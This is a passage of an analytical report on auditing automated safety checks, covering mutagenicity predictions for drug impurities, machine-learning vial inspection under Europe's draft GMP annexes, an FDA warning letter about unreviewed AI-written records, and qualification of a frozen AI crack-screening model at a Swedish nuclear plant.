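Lhasa Limited summarises a study in which the FDA's drug centre ran 1,002 impurities through Derek and two statistical models, then had experts review the results. The experts overturned 26% of the default predictions, most often because the training compounds had the alert in a different environment or contained other alerts that the impurity lacked. The summary gives figures of 24% for downgrades from positive and 4.6% for upgrades from negative.

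The smaller figure is more worrying because M7 allows a company to skip the review when both programs find nothing. The FDA's scheme used three models, so the share could differ for a company that runs two. An overturned prediction does not prove a mistake either, and the study checked its approach against laboratory results for only 36 compounds.

Sometimes a program cannot give a clear answer. Derek returned "equivocal" for 24 of the impurities. Review changed ten of these to positive and seven to negative, and left seven equivocal. A chemical may also lie outside a model's domain of applicability, the range of structures for which its predictions are reliable. For example, a statistical model trained on small carbon-based molecules has little relevant data for a compound with many boron atoms. The program should then report "out of domain" instead of a prediction, much as an inspection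 machine can leave an unclear vial for a person to check.

FDA doesn't accept one negative and one out-of-domain result as enough for Class 5. The company has to add something:

- Ames results for structurally similar chemicals
- an expert's assessment of whether the structure can react with DNA
- a prediction from another validated model of the same type, with the chemical inside its domain

FDA considers it unlikely that a mutagen would fall outside a model's domain, because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA. This is plausible for familiar reactions, but a structure is often out of domain because it is unfamiliar. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* used companies' confidential data to study how likely a mutagen is to be missed under different combinations of results. If a company has the option of using another model,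 it could also keep trying models until one gave a negative result. Honma counts more than twenty tools for predicting Ames results. An auditor should therefore ask for every model the company ran, including those whose output it left out.

Class 4 covers impurities that share their alert with the drug itself, when the drug has tested negative. The company may then treat the impurity as non-mutagenic too, but the expert has to show that the alert has the same position and surroundings in both molecules. FDA staff reviewed 109 internal consultations partly to identify where such similarity arguments fail.

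### What the company must document

A marketing application must state each impurity's class and the reasons for it, and include the prediction results and a description of the systems that produced them. FDA recommends a summary table showing the chemical structure, each program's result (including "out of domain"), any Ames result, the class and the expert's analysis. Full prediction reports go into a separate part of the application.

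The program's name and version "can also be noted" in the table, but an auditor needs them because developers regularly add new test data and refine their alerts, so the same structure may get a different answer a year later. FDA generally rejects predictions from models developed before 2014 and recommends that companies rerun their predictions before the first marketing application. Checking either point requires knowing the version. During development, companies don't need to repeat the predictions unless new evidence suggests that one is wrong.

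FDA review staff triage the companies' predictions and send questionable or poorly documented ones to in-house specialists. Submitting a prediction with too little explanation can therefore delay a company, even when the prediction is correct.

### A checklist for the model and another for the prediction

Models used under M7 should follow five validation principles from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that also standardises chemical tests. FDA spells out their meaning for Ames predictions, and they convert easily into an auditor's questions:

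| OECD principle | Question about the model |
|---|---|
| Defined endpoint | Did the developers train it on results from the standard Ames protocol? |
| Unambiguous algorithm | Have they disclosed the algorithm and said whether it is rule-based or statistical? |
| Defined domain of applicability | How does the program decide that a chemical is too unfamiliar, and does it warn the user? |
| Goodness of fit, robustness and predictivity | How well did it do in cross-validation and on outside chemicals, and what shows that it isn't overfitted? |
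| Mechanistic interpretation | Is there enough information to judge whether its features make chemical sense? |

Companies supply this information on a standard form when a regulator requests it. The last question is easy to answer for a rule-based program, since its rules normally come with a mechanism. A learned model can provide its fragments, but a chemist has to supply the mechanism.

A model can pass all five and still give a bad answer about one chemical. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore covers individual predictions as well, under four further principles. Applied to the aromatic amine, they look like this:

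| Principle for a prediction | Question about the aromatic amine |
|---|---|
| Correct input | Does the structure in the software match the real impurity, atom for atom? |
| Within the domain of applicability | Did the training data include amines with a similar electron-withdrawing group? |
| Reliable prediction | Was the model right about the closest tested compounds? |
| Fit for purpose | Is the output a prediction of the Ames result, which is what M7 requires? |

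Asking about the input catches mistakes. When a company submits a structure only as a picture, FDA's specialists must redraw it before running their own models, and FDA warns that redrawing can introduce errors.

If a conclusion rests on several predictions, the assessor examines each of them and then how the company combined them. The framework's second edition added a reporting format for this case to fill a gap OECD had identified in the first. For industrial chemicals, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) says regulators will complete the checklist, though companies may go through it themselves beforehand. This makes sense because a company that completes its own audit has an interest in the result.

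### How well the models predict

Published performance depends heavily on which chemicals the developers used. *SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains* reports 90.7% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity for a learned model on 7,535 compounds that its developers had assembled. Two international challenges in Japan set a harder task, using unpublished Ames results that companies had filed under a Japanese safety law, so the developers could not have trained on them beforehand.

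*Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures* (Uesawa, 2024) compared 109 models from these challenges, which covered 12,140 chemicals in 2014–2017 and 1,589 in 2020–2022. The best model had an estimated balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 76.9%. The top four models all came from Meiji Pharmaceutical University, where Uesawa works. Derek Nexus came sixth on a combined score.

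Each team could choose which chemicals to predict, and models that covered fewer tended to score better. Uesawa therefore used this trend to estimate how each model would have scored on all the chemicals. He did not rerun the models, and the trend was weak. For the model with the best combined score, he estimated that the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, would rise from 53% on all the chemicals to 63% if it covered only 30% of them. A vendor's figures mean little without the share of chemicals that the model left out.

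Honma describes progress from a sensitivity below 50% for new chemicals in 2014 to an average accuracy of about 85% now. These are different measures, and a program that called every chemical harmless would also be about 85% accurate, because about 85% of the chemicals in both challenges tested negative. Uesawa gives better evidence of improvement. Almost all the tools did better in the second phase of the first challenge, after the organisers had released the answers from the first phase. Results in the second challenge were generally weaker, which suggests that some of that gain did not carry over to newer chemicals.

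### The Ames test disagrees with itself

All these figures use the laboratory result as the ground truth, but repeated Ames tests don't always agree. Raitano, Pronk and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and uncertainty of data from genotoxicity test guidelines*, examined 78 compounds from European pesticide files with at least three acceptable Ames studies each. For 22% of them, no more than 85% of the studies gave the same result. One differing result is enough to put a compound with six or fewer studies in that group. The tests followed the same official guideline, which leaves laboratories some freedom over details. Other kinds of genetic test were much less consistent, with 56% to 77% of compounds at or below 85% agreement.

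*Bacterial mutagenicity test data*, from a task force of Japan's drug manufacturers, cites earlier research that found a similar level of disagreement, about 13%. The task force also retested 35 chemicals from the training set of CASE Ultra, a widely used statistical program. Four of the 15 listed as mutagens tested negative. Two listed as non-mutagens tested positive, but the task force blamed its own choice of solvent, so a new laboratory result isn't necessarily better than the old one.

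A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every test has the same chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others. Two tests agree if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.87

This gives an *e* of about 7%. Three tests would then all agree for about 80% of compounds, which roughly matches what Raitano and colleagues found.

In a set of 1,000 chemicals that includes 100 mutagens, the test would correctly label 93 of the mutagens as positive but also mislabel 63 of the other 900 as positive. A flawless model graded against these labels would appear to miss 63 of the 156 positives, giving it a sensitivity of only 60%. Its balanced accuracy would be about 79%, barely above the best result in the Japanese challenges.

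The real effect is probably smaller than this calculation suggests. Raitano and colleagues found that disagreement was more common for compounds whose studies were mostly positive or unclear. Clearly harmless chemicals should therefore get fewer wrong labels than the calculation assumes. Still, some of the errors that developers attribute to their models must be errors in the labels.

This uncertainty can also serve as an excuse. Foster and colleagues, who discuss reviews carried out with Derek and its statistical companion Sarah, write that the accuracy of predictions with expert review compares favourably with the reproducibility of the Ames test. Honma goes further and considers the two-model method, correctly applied, scientifically equivalent to a laboratory test. That seems fair when laboratories have already tested several chemicals closely related to the impurity, but the challenge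 results don't support it for new kinds of chemicals.

### Do two systems catch each other's errors?

Instem's *Mutagenicity Assessment Under ICH M7*, a software vendor's account of the guideline, calls the two methods "independent lines of evidence". How much the second method adds depends on whether the two are in fact independent.

Suppose each program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and the company treats an impurity as suspect if either one flags it. Among 1,000 impurities, 150 are mutagens. One program alone would miss 30 of them and wrongly flag 170 harmless compounds. If each program misses a share *m* of the mutagens, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

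*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The same reasoning gives the number of harmless compounds that at least one program flags:

| Correlation between errors | Mutagens that both miss | Harmless compounds flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6 | 306 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 238 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 30 | 170 |

The second program prevents four out of five misses if the two programs' errors are independent, but also leads to many more false calls; it prevents no misses if the errors are identical. Foster, Fowkes and colleagues say more cautiously in *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* that two systems "may" raise sensitivity and accuracy but also create more work for reviewers.

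The errors of the two kinds of program are likely to be somewhat correlated, because people write rules after studying Ames results and statistical programs learn from Ames results, often the same ones. The first Japanese challenge gave the makers of both kinds of program the same answers after each phase. If one of those answers is wrong, a chemist may write it into a rule while the statistical program trains on it. The two programs will then agree on the wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Both also predict Ames results, so a mutagen that the Ames test would miss may well pass both programs.

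The two programs often flag different chemicals, though. *Screening for Ames mutagenicity of food flavor chemicals by (quantitative) structure-activity relationship* reports the results of running 3,942 flavour chemicals through Derek and CASE Ultra. Derek flagged 155 and CASE Ultra 287, with only 75 in common, which left 80 flagged only by Derek and 212 only by CASE Ultra. Many of those may have been false alarms, but a rule can cover a reaction for which there are few test results, and a statistical model can pick up a pattern that no chemist has named.

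The researchers then ran Ames tests on ten of the chemicals with positive predictions, and nine were mutagenic. This supports the programs' precision but is not evidence about any mutagens they missed, which would be among the 3,575 chemicals that neither program flagged.

Running Ames tests on a random sample of chemicals that both programs pass would measure their shared errors directly. If 300 such chemicals all tested negative, fewer than 1% of the rest would be positive, with 95% confidence. Even then, up to 36 of the flavour chemicals could be mutagens. At more than $10,000 a test, the sample would cost over $3 million, which is a large sum for one company but a modest one for an industry that relies on the same few programs.

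## Inspecting medicine vials: the records Europe's draft Annex 22 asks for

A factory that fills injectable medicine makes a new safety decision for every vial, whereas a drug company can classify an impurity once and rely on the answer for years. Manufacturing rules require the factory to inspect each container after filling and closing it, and to remove any with a visible defect, such as a crack or a particle in the liquid. According to *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects*, factories often then check a sample of the vials that passed.

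People can do this work, but slowly. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide to inspecting injectables, recommends looking at each vial for about 5 seconds against a white background and 5 against a black one. At that pace, a batch of 100,000 vials would take about 278 hours. The guide also recommends a break after every 30 minutes and a maximum of four hours of inspection per shift, so one inspector would need at least 70 shifts.

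### From moving liquid to a verdict

An inspection machine usually stands between the filling equipment and the packaging line. It spins each vial and photographs it while the liquid is still moving. If the machine uses hand-set rules, it rejects the vial when something above a size limit has moved between photographs.

Air bubbles move too. Jambon, Forat and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, tested a small machine of this type, with a size limit of 0.1 millimetres for most vials. It inspected each of 16 vials 30 times. For 50-millilitre vials, it missed the defect in 23% of inspections of defective vials and flagged sound vials in 22% of inspections. For 10-millilitre vials, those rates were 95% and 42%. Three technicians made no mistakes on the same vials. The study's summary gives the machine's detection rate as 28%,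 but that is the figure for textile fibres. The detailed results work out at 41% for all the defective vials.

One hospital machine and 16 vials are weak evidence about industrial equipment, but factories also have trouble with bubbles. In Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025), Jorge Delgado of the drug company Amgen cites estimates that older machines reject up to 20% of good product, and sometimes more, because they mistake glare for cracks or bubbles for particles. *Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, explains that better tuning doesn't solve this because engineers can't write a rule for every variation in the product, and rules strict enough to catch the true defects also make the machine eject sound vials. A learned classifier can instead learn to tell a bubble from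 a splinter from examples.

### Measuring the people a machine replaces

Posset and colleagues recommend that a machine detect defects at least as well as qualified human inspectors. But inspectors don't always give the same verdict on the same vial. USP's *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections*, guidance from the organisation that sets US medicine standards, calls visual inspection "a probabilistic process". A single pass through a test set would therefore be a poor measure of either the inspectors or the machine.

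Julius Knapp's method deals with this by repeating the inspection. Inspectors examine the same set of vials at least ten times, the machine does the same, and each vial gets a rejection rate. By convention, the comparison concentrates on the "reject zone", the vials that people reject at least 70% of the time. Take three defective vials:

| Vial | Inspectors reject it | Machine rejects it |
|---|---|---|
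| Cracked neck | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Glass splinter | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Faint fibre | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The crack and the splinter are in the reject zone. The inspectors average 90% there and the machine averages 95%, so the machine passes, although it never detects the fibre. The method compares a machine with human judgement, which can differ from the ground truth. ISPE also warns that the method is inadequate for more detailed analysis.

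Posset and colleagues report Knapp's finding that no more than 25% of the vials in a test set should be defective, and say that most sets contain about 10%, because human inspectors who see many defects start to reject too readily. Machines are not affected in this way, so the guide allows a factory to leave out the sound vials when it tests a machine against fixed detection rates. This saves effort but leaves the machine's false-call rate unmeasured. For human inspectors, the guide suggests a false-call limit of 5% to 10%.

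### One deep-learning line and its numbers

*Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned system for inspecting strips of five plastic vials. Bonfiglioli Engineering, which makes the machine, co-designed the system and funded Ferrari's doctorate.

Defects are rare, so the team trained the network only on defect-free strips. The network compresses each picture into 64 numbers and then redraws it from them. Because of its training, it redraws defect-free strips well and defects badly. In one case, it redrew a burn mark as a bubble. The score is the mismatch between the original picture and the redrawn one.

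The software cuts three photographs of each strip into 60 patches and rejects the whole strip if any patch exceeds its threshold. This makes a missed defect less likely but increases false calls. If each sound patch had a 0.1% chance of a false call, independently of the others, the software would reject 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or 5.8%, of sound strips.

The training set contains 2,815,200 patches from only 782 strips, because the team photographed each strip in ten separate runs and cut every image into patches. The number of strips is a better guide to how much natural variation the data contains.

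For the final test, the customer supplied a Knapp kit of 141 defective and 120 sound strips. The machine inspected each strip ten times, and a strip counted as correctly classified if at least seven of the ten results were right. The success rate was 96.8% for defective strips and 96.0% for sound ones.

It isn't clear which of these is the sensitivity, because Ferrari and colleagues don't define "positive". Their accuracy for whole strips fits if "positive" means defective, but their accuracy for individual patches fits only if it means sound. Also, no whole number of strips out of either 141 or 120 gives the more exact figure of 96.76%, so they must have counted differently from how they describe. The individual verdicts would probably settle both points, but the test data are not public.

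The seven-of-ten rule can also overstate a machine's performance. If the machine catches the defect in a particular strip nine times in ten, that strip will count as correct 98.7% of the time. On a production line that inspects each strip once, the machine would miss that defect one time in ten.

The machine had to do at least as well as human inspectors on the same kit, but Ferrari and colleagues don't publish the inspectors' results, so readers can't tell whether it did. About 54% of the strips were defective, more than twice the maximum share in Posset and colleagues' guide, which may have distorted the human results. With so few strips, the true rate could be about 92% even though the measured rate was 96% or 97%.

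Even so, the machine seems to have wrongly rejected only about 3% to 5% of sound strips, which would be a large improvement on 20% if the products are comparable.

### The file a factory would need before switching the model on

Draft Annex 22 would require much of the evidence that the Ferrari study leaves out. A working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it together with PIC/S, a scheme through which national medicines inspectorates cooperate. ECA Academy's *Annex 11 Draft* gives the consultation period as 7 July to 7 October 2025. The annex would become part of the European guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) and cover trained models whose use directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The factory would have to review the documentation and have it available, even if a supplier had trained and tested the model.

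The file starts with the intended use. A specialist in the process describes the vials the model will see, including rare variations, and approves the description before acceptance testing begins. Where it makes sense, the factory divides the vials into subgroups, for example by site, equipment, material or type of defect. Without subgroups, the hospital machine's overall miss rate of 59% would have hidden the difference between 23% for large vials and 95% for small ones.

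The factory then sets acceptance criteria for measures such as sensitivity and specificity. These criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so a factory that has never measured its inspectors' performance must do that first. This minimum is sensible but gives little protection against defects that people rarely notice. If inspectors catch only 40% of faint fibres, a model that also catches 40% would meet it.

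The test data must include enough examples of every subgroup for adequate statistical confidence. The labels must also be verified, for example by several independent experts or by laboratory tests. The draft advises against using generative AI to create test images or labels.

Most of the remaining conditions on test data keep the data away from the model's developers. If the factory splits one pool of images into training and test data, it must do so before training starts, and the developers must never have had access to the test images. The factory must log every access and change to the test data and keep no copies elsewhere. If a small company can't separate its staff this way, anyone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

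The factory must also record how many times it has used the test data. Suppose a model that falls just short of the standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers test ten such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The true figure would be lower, because results from versions of one model on the same test data aren't independent. But an auditor still needs to know about the other nine attempts, which a report on the successful version alone would leave out.

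For physical products, the separation between training and test data normally applies to the objects as well as the pictures, so a new photograph of a vial used in training is not independent test data. The factory must keep the test data and, where relevant, the vials. Stored images are enough to test a new version of the software, but testing a new camera requires the vials.

During testing, the system must record which features contributed to each classification, using heatmaps or numerical methods such as SHAP and LIME where applicable. People must review those features before approving the results. The system must also log the model's confidence score for each test item where applicable. The factory should consider having the model output "undecided" when its confidence is very low. For example, vials with defect scores between 0.40 and 0.60 could go to an inspector. If 600 vials in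 a batch of 100,000 fell in that range, checking them at 10 seconds each would take 100 minutes. This wouldn't catch a defective vial that the model confidently classifies as good, such as one with a glass splinter and a score of 0.12.

### What the drafts require in production

Once the model is in use, any change to it, to the surrounding system or to the vials must go through change control. The factory must document the change, decide whether to retest the model and justify any decision not to. It must also be able to detect unauthorised changes and monitor the model's performance and the incoming images for drift.

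Monitoring the reject rate is not enough to catch a loss of sensitivity. In the example from the start of the report, the system rejects 1,094 vials per 100,000, of which 95 are defective. If a fading lamp lowered sensitivity from 95% to 50%, the system would reject only 50 defective vials, and the total would fall to 1,049. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 33 up or down, so a drop of 45 in one batch would hardly stand out.

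Monitoring the images themselves may give an earlier warning. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) describes a system that checks for defects and separately measures how far the network's internal summary of an image lies from the normal range. Such a monitor might detect that the images are getting darker even if no vial looks defective.

Draft Annex 22 requires features and confidence scores to be recorded only during testing. It has no general requirement to keep the image, score or explanation behind each verdict in production. It does require records where a model advises a human operator and the factory has therefore tested the model less thoroughly, but this does not cover a line that rejects vials automatically.

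PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a draft revision of the rules on computerised systems, adds an audit trail of "all manual user interactions". If someone changes a setting, the system must automatically record the person, their role, the old and new values and the time, and prompt them for a reason. No user may edit the trail. People who weren't involved in the work must review it, normally before the factory releases the batch. Alarms go into a separate log, with the name of whoever acknowledged them.

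The audit trail would show that a supervisor lowered the threshold, but it wouldn't have to show that the classifier rejected vial 20,316 with a score of 0.83, because an automatic verdict isn't a manual interaction. The draft protects manufacturing data from deletion after a process such as product release is complete. That would presumably cover any stored scores, but it doesn't require the machine to store them.

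The hot-bearing detectors in Ohio logged every temperature, including those that triggered no alert, so investigators could reconstruct what happened that night. A vial line could meet the specific logging requirements in both drafts and still not keep enough records for such a reconstruction. Some machines already keep more than the drafts require. Those in ISPE's project stored all images of ejected products, which helps in investigating false rejections but not missed defects.

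### The record for one rejected vial

Suppose the system rejects vial 20,316 and an inspector then accepts it because the suspected particle is an air bubble. An auditor can use a record of that one decision to trace and repeat it, but also needs the history of the model and the production line. The entries below are invented.

| Record | Entry | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| Images, score and threshold | Three photographs; 0.83 against 0.50 | Neither draft in production |
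| Features behind the score | Heatmap, brightest near the liquid's surface | Annex 22, in testing only |
| Human action | Inspector 12 changed "reject" to "accept" at 14:09; reason: air bubble | Annex 11 |
| Threshold history | Supervisor lowered it from 0.55 to 0.50 on 3 March; reason: missed fibres | Annex 11 |
| Model identity | Version 2.1; its hash matches the approved file | Annex 22, though it doesn't prescribe a hash |
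| Equipment changes | Technician replaced the lamp on 1 March; retest passed | Annex 22 |
| Drift | Image brightness within its limits that day | Annex 22 |
| Test evidence | Results for each subgroup, with the test vials in storage | Annex 22 |
| Use of the test set | Two uses; access log shows no developers | Annex 22 |
| Training history | Which labelled images the model learned from, and when | Neither draft in this detail |
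| Review before release | Quality staff checked the override and the threshold change | Annex 11 |

The photographs let someone check the inspector's reason, since bubbles usually rise and glass sinks. The threshold history helps them tell whether the supervisor's change caused the false rejection. A score of 0.83 would have led to a rejection under the old limit too, so the change didn't cause this one, though it would have if the score had been 0.52.

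The training history could help explain why a bubble got such a high score. Perhaps someone had labelled several bubbles as glass. The tool that Chen and colleagues developed logs whether each image served for training, validation or testing and when the model used it. It also estimates the effect of a training image on a particular prediction:

influence = Σ ∇*L*(*θ*, training image) · ∇*L*(*θ*, vial image)

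Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters at a saved stage of training, and *L* measures the model's error on an image. Each gradient ∇*L* shows how a change in the parameters would affect that error. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from the training image pushed the model towards its prediction for the vial. The tool adds up the results over several saved stages. Engineers could then check the labels of the most influential images.

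Logging added less than 2% to the training time of a small image classifier and produced 1.2 gigabytes of data for 60,000 images over 100 rounds of training. More complex medical models took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long to train with logging. Ferrari and colleagues trained on about 2.8 million patches for ten rounds, so a similar log for their network might be about 6 gigabytes if its size grew in proportion. Storing that log would cost little, but the extra training time might be expensive. Chen and colleagues didn't test the tool on inspection images, and it can't detect a developer who deliberately bypasses the logging.

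Draft Annex 22 requires measures to keep test images from leaking into training. The same log could help show whether they had, but an access log alone records only who opened the data.

### Finding defects among the vials that passed

Records of rejected vials don't show how many defective vials passed. In the 100,000-vial example, 5 of the 98,906 passed vials are defective. The obvious check is to reinspect a random sample of the passed vials. Slides on FDA's website show such sampling as a standard step after every unit has been inspected.

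If quality staff check 500 passed vials, the chance that the sample includes any of the five is 2.5%. If the machine had failed and passed all 100 defective vials, a sample of 500 would still contain none of them about 61% of the time. When defects are this rare, a clean sample is poor evidence that the machine is working.

The zero-failure bound is 3/*n*, so staff would have to inspect about 59,000 vials without finding a defect to show with 95% confidence that the defect rate is no higher than 5 in 98,906. This would take 165 hours at 10 seconds per vial and repeat more than half of the work the machine was meant to replace. The inspectors would also miss some defects. ECA Academy's *The Role of Visual Inspection in the Release of Parenterals* likewise notes that the first inspection can't rule out that defects remain in the batch.

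It is much cheaper to send known defects through the machine. Suppose staff run 300 seeded vials, each with a different known defect, and the machine catches 285. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, and the true value probably lies between about 92% and 97%. Inspectors also re-examine the 1,094 rejects from ordinary production, which takes about three hours, and find 95 real defects. If *s* is the sensitivity, the number missed is approximately

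95 × (1 − *s*)/*s*

At 95% sensitivity, this gives 5 missed vials, and sensitivities between 92% and 97% give 3 to 8. The factory gets this estimate from 300 seeded vials and three hours of re-inspection, while random sampling would require tens of thousands of vials.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the seeded defects resemble real ones. If an engineer uses large, dark particles and the real ones are mostly pale fibres, the measured sensitivity will be too high. Posset and colleagues therefore recommend qualification kits made of production materials, or substitutes with similar physical and optical properties. The mix of defect types also affects the estimate, so it is safer to calculate the sensitivity for each type and weight the results by how common each type is in production.

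Staff also have to count the seeded vials in and out, because one left in the batch would put a vial known to be defective on the market.

If the machine stores its scores, inspectors could also re-inspect passed vials that scored just under the threshold. This should find more defects per hour than random sampling. It would still miss the splinter that scored 0.12, so it can supplement the seeded test but can't give a reliable overall miss rate.

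### The dispute over generative models

Draft Annex 22 covers only frozen models that give identical outputs for identical inputs. It rules out critical use of models that keep learning in production, models whose answers can vary, generative AI and large language models. These limits fit existing practice in vial inspection fairly well. *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* recommends freezing the trained model and validating it with the methods factories already use.

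One argument for the exclusion is that failures of a non-deterministic system are harder to investigate. *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, a consultant's November 2026 column in Pharmaceutical Online, gives the example of an AI agent that checks a production record against the limits for the wrong strength of a medicine. When a deterministic system fails, investigators can often find one main cause and correct it. A non-deterministic system also makes some errors by chance, and a fault in its source data can be mistaken for one of them.

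Many commenters on the draft objected to a blanket ban. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that they wanted the rules to depend on how critical the task is and how well people control and oversee it. EMA then scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to reassess the exclusion in the draft PIC/S text and discuss possible safeguards for generative models.

Vial inspection gives some support to the critics. Human inspectors' answers vary, and factories have used Knapp's method for decades to measure how often those answers are right. Factories could test a model whose answers vary by running it through the same kit of vials ten times. Even a frozen model can change its verdict on a vial, because the liquid moves differently each time the machine spins it.

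The exclusion preserves the ability to replay a decision from a stored image. This helps in an investigation, but only if the factory has kept the image, which neither draft specifically requires in production. I therefore expect the exclusion would achieve more if the final text also required factories to keep the images.

The wording could also rule out systems that nobody seems to have wanted to exclude. Ferrari and colleagues' network is a "generative adversarial network", but it is frozen, and the inspection software only compares its redrawn picture with the original. The draft's reasoning about varying outputs gives no grounds for banning it. But the glossary doesn't define generative AI, so an inspector could still count the network as generative AI because of its name.

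Reviewers had finished going through the comments on Annex 22 by April 2026, according to Paris, but the group working on Annex 11 still had about 2,900 comments to examine in detail. Both texts were apparently still drafts at the end of 2026. Scilife, a software vendor, advises companies to apply the existing Annex 11 and general guidance on validation and risk until Annex 22 takes effect.

### The Purolea letter

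American regulators have meanwhile dealt with a much cruder use of AI. The FDA sent a warning letter dated 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

Purolea used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records, not to inspect products. FDA's investigators found that the company had distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process. The owner replied that she hadn't known about this requirement because the AI agent "never told" her. The investigators also found insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes.

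In the letter, FDA cites the company for failing to check the documents it used AI to prepare, but does not object to using AI for them. If production resumes, FDA says, an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear any AI output used to help with manufacturing compliance. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), reads the letter the same way. She adds that FDA focused on what the AI produced and didn't examine what the company had put into it.

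The principle also applies to vial inspection, although the letter wasn't written for it. Draft Annex 11 also holds a factory fully responsible when it relies on a supplier's testing of a computer system. Personally reviewing 100,000 automatic decisions per batch would make the machine pointless, but a quality unit can review the model's test results, the changes to its settings and the evidence about missed defects before it releases the batch.

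## Finding cracks in nuclear reactor welds: qualifying a frozen model

A vial factory can test its classifier on several hundred defective vials, but nuclear inspectors have far fewer cracks to test with, because real ones are rare and realistic test pieces are slow and expensive to make. A missed crack in a reactor can also do far more harm than a missed defect in a vial. Operators therefore often have to qualify an inspection method, which means formally proving that it finds the flaws it is meant to find before they use it. In June 2025, the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden carried out the first qualified nuclear inspection in which a learned classifier screened the data.

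### A quarter of an inch in four miles

In a pressurised water reactor, a thick steel lid closes the vessel that holds the fuel. The lid has 60 to 80 openings, called penetrations, for metal tubes that let operators control the nuclear reaction. Heat and pressure can crack the tubes or the welds that hold them in place. During maintenance shutdowns, inspectors move an ultrasonic probe over the inside surface of each penetration. The probe sends high-frequency sound into the metal and records what returns. The tip of a crack scatters some of the sound, and the arrival time of this faint signal shows how deep the tip lies.

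An analyst then reads the recordings. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), one lid produces the equivalent of four miles of data, and the signals that deserve a closer look take up about a quarter of an inch, or roughly one part in a million. A report for the US regulator put the reading time at about 90 minutes per penetration, or 90 to 120 hours per lid. Analysts get tired working in shifts around the clock to finish before the reactor restarts.

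The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does research for electricity companies. It worked with Trueflaw, a Finnish company, to develop a model that processes the data before the analysts review it. The developers trained it on recordings from cancelled or decommissioned components and added virtual flaws, which are artificial flaw signals placed in real recordings. Such software can flag a whole region or draw a box around a single signal. EPRI prefers boxes, although they require more training data and more detailed labels.

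In American field trials, the model flagged about 3% of the data, or about 630 feet of the four miles. EPRI (2025) reports that review time in one trial fell from four days to about four hours. The developers freeze the model once it has qualified. An EPRI technical leader told the journal that "qualification would be impossible" if the model kept learning in the field.

### How the model qualified at Ringhals

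Most of the public detail about Ringhals comes from EPRI, which co-developed the system and has an interest in its success, but other organisations also took part. *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a news item from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT), names Wesdyne as the inspection company and the Swedish Qualification Centre as the body that issued the qualification.

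Trueflaw had built the model several years earlier, in 2020. Virkkunen (2025), the company's chief executive, describes the inspection as very difficult, with little data and few flaws to learn from. In 2021 the model found every flaw in a set of qualification data. Field trials followed in 2022 and 2023, at plants with a different operator and manufacturer.

EPRI Journal describes the Swedish process in this order:

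1. Ringhals had no mock-ups of its own, so EPRI shipped over American ones, which are pieces of metal containing known flaws. The Swedish body examined them and approved their use.
2. In an open trial, inspectors tried the method on pieces they could study beforehand.
3. In a blind trial, the inspectors didn't know where the flaws were. The model went first and had to flag every flaw before any analyst could see the data. It did.
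4. The analysts received the flagged areas, with access to the rest of the data, and finished their part of the test. All of them passed.
5. In the first outage, the model screened all the data, but the analysts didn't trust it and read everything themselves.
6. Within several days, they were confident that it wasn't missing anything. In the second outage, the plant relied on the model from the start.

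Energy Central's *2025 EPRI Nuclear Technology Transfer Awards* reports that review effort at Ringhals Unit 3 fell by up to 95%. The figure accompanied a prize EPRI gave for using its own tool.

The analysts' days of double-checking are weaker evidence of the model's sensitivity than they appear. If a lid has no cracks, double-checking can't reveal that the model tends to miss them, and EPRI Journal doesn't report how many real flaws there were in either outage. By reading all the data, the analysts could learn how often the model raised false calls, but the evidence for its sensitivity has to come mainly from the blind trial.

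EPRI Journal doesn't give the number of flaws in that trial either, and a perfect score means little without it. If there were ten flaws, the zero-failure calculation would show only that the miss rate is below 26%, with 95% confidence. A model that misses one flaw in ten would pass such a trial 35% of the time. Qualification bodies compensate by choosing flaws that are especially hard to detect, so a pass may be stronger evidence about ordinary cracks than these figures suggest. The calculation also assumes that the developers had never seen the test flaws. EPRI both co-developed the model and supplied the mock-ups, so an auditor should ask whether any data from those mock-ups was used for training or for the 2021 test.

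### Who answers for the data that nobody reads

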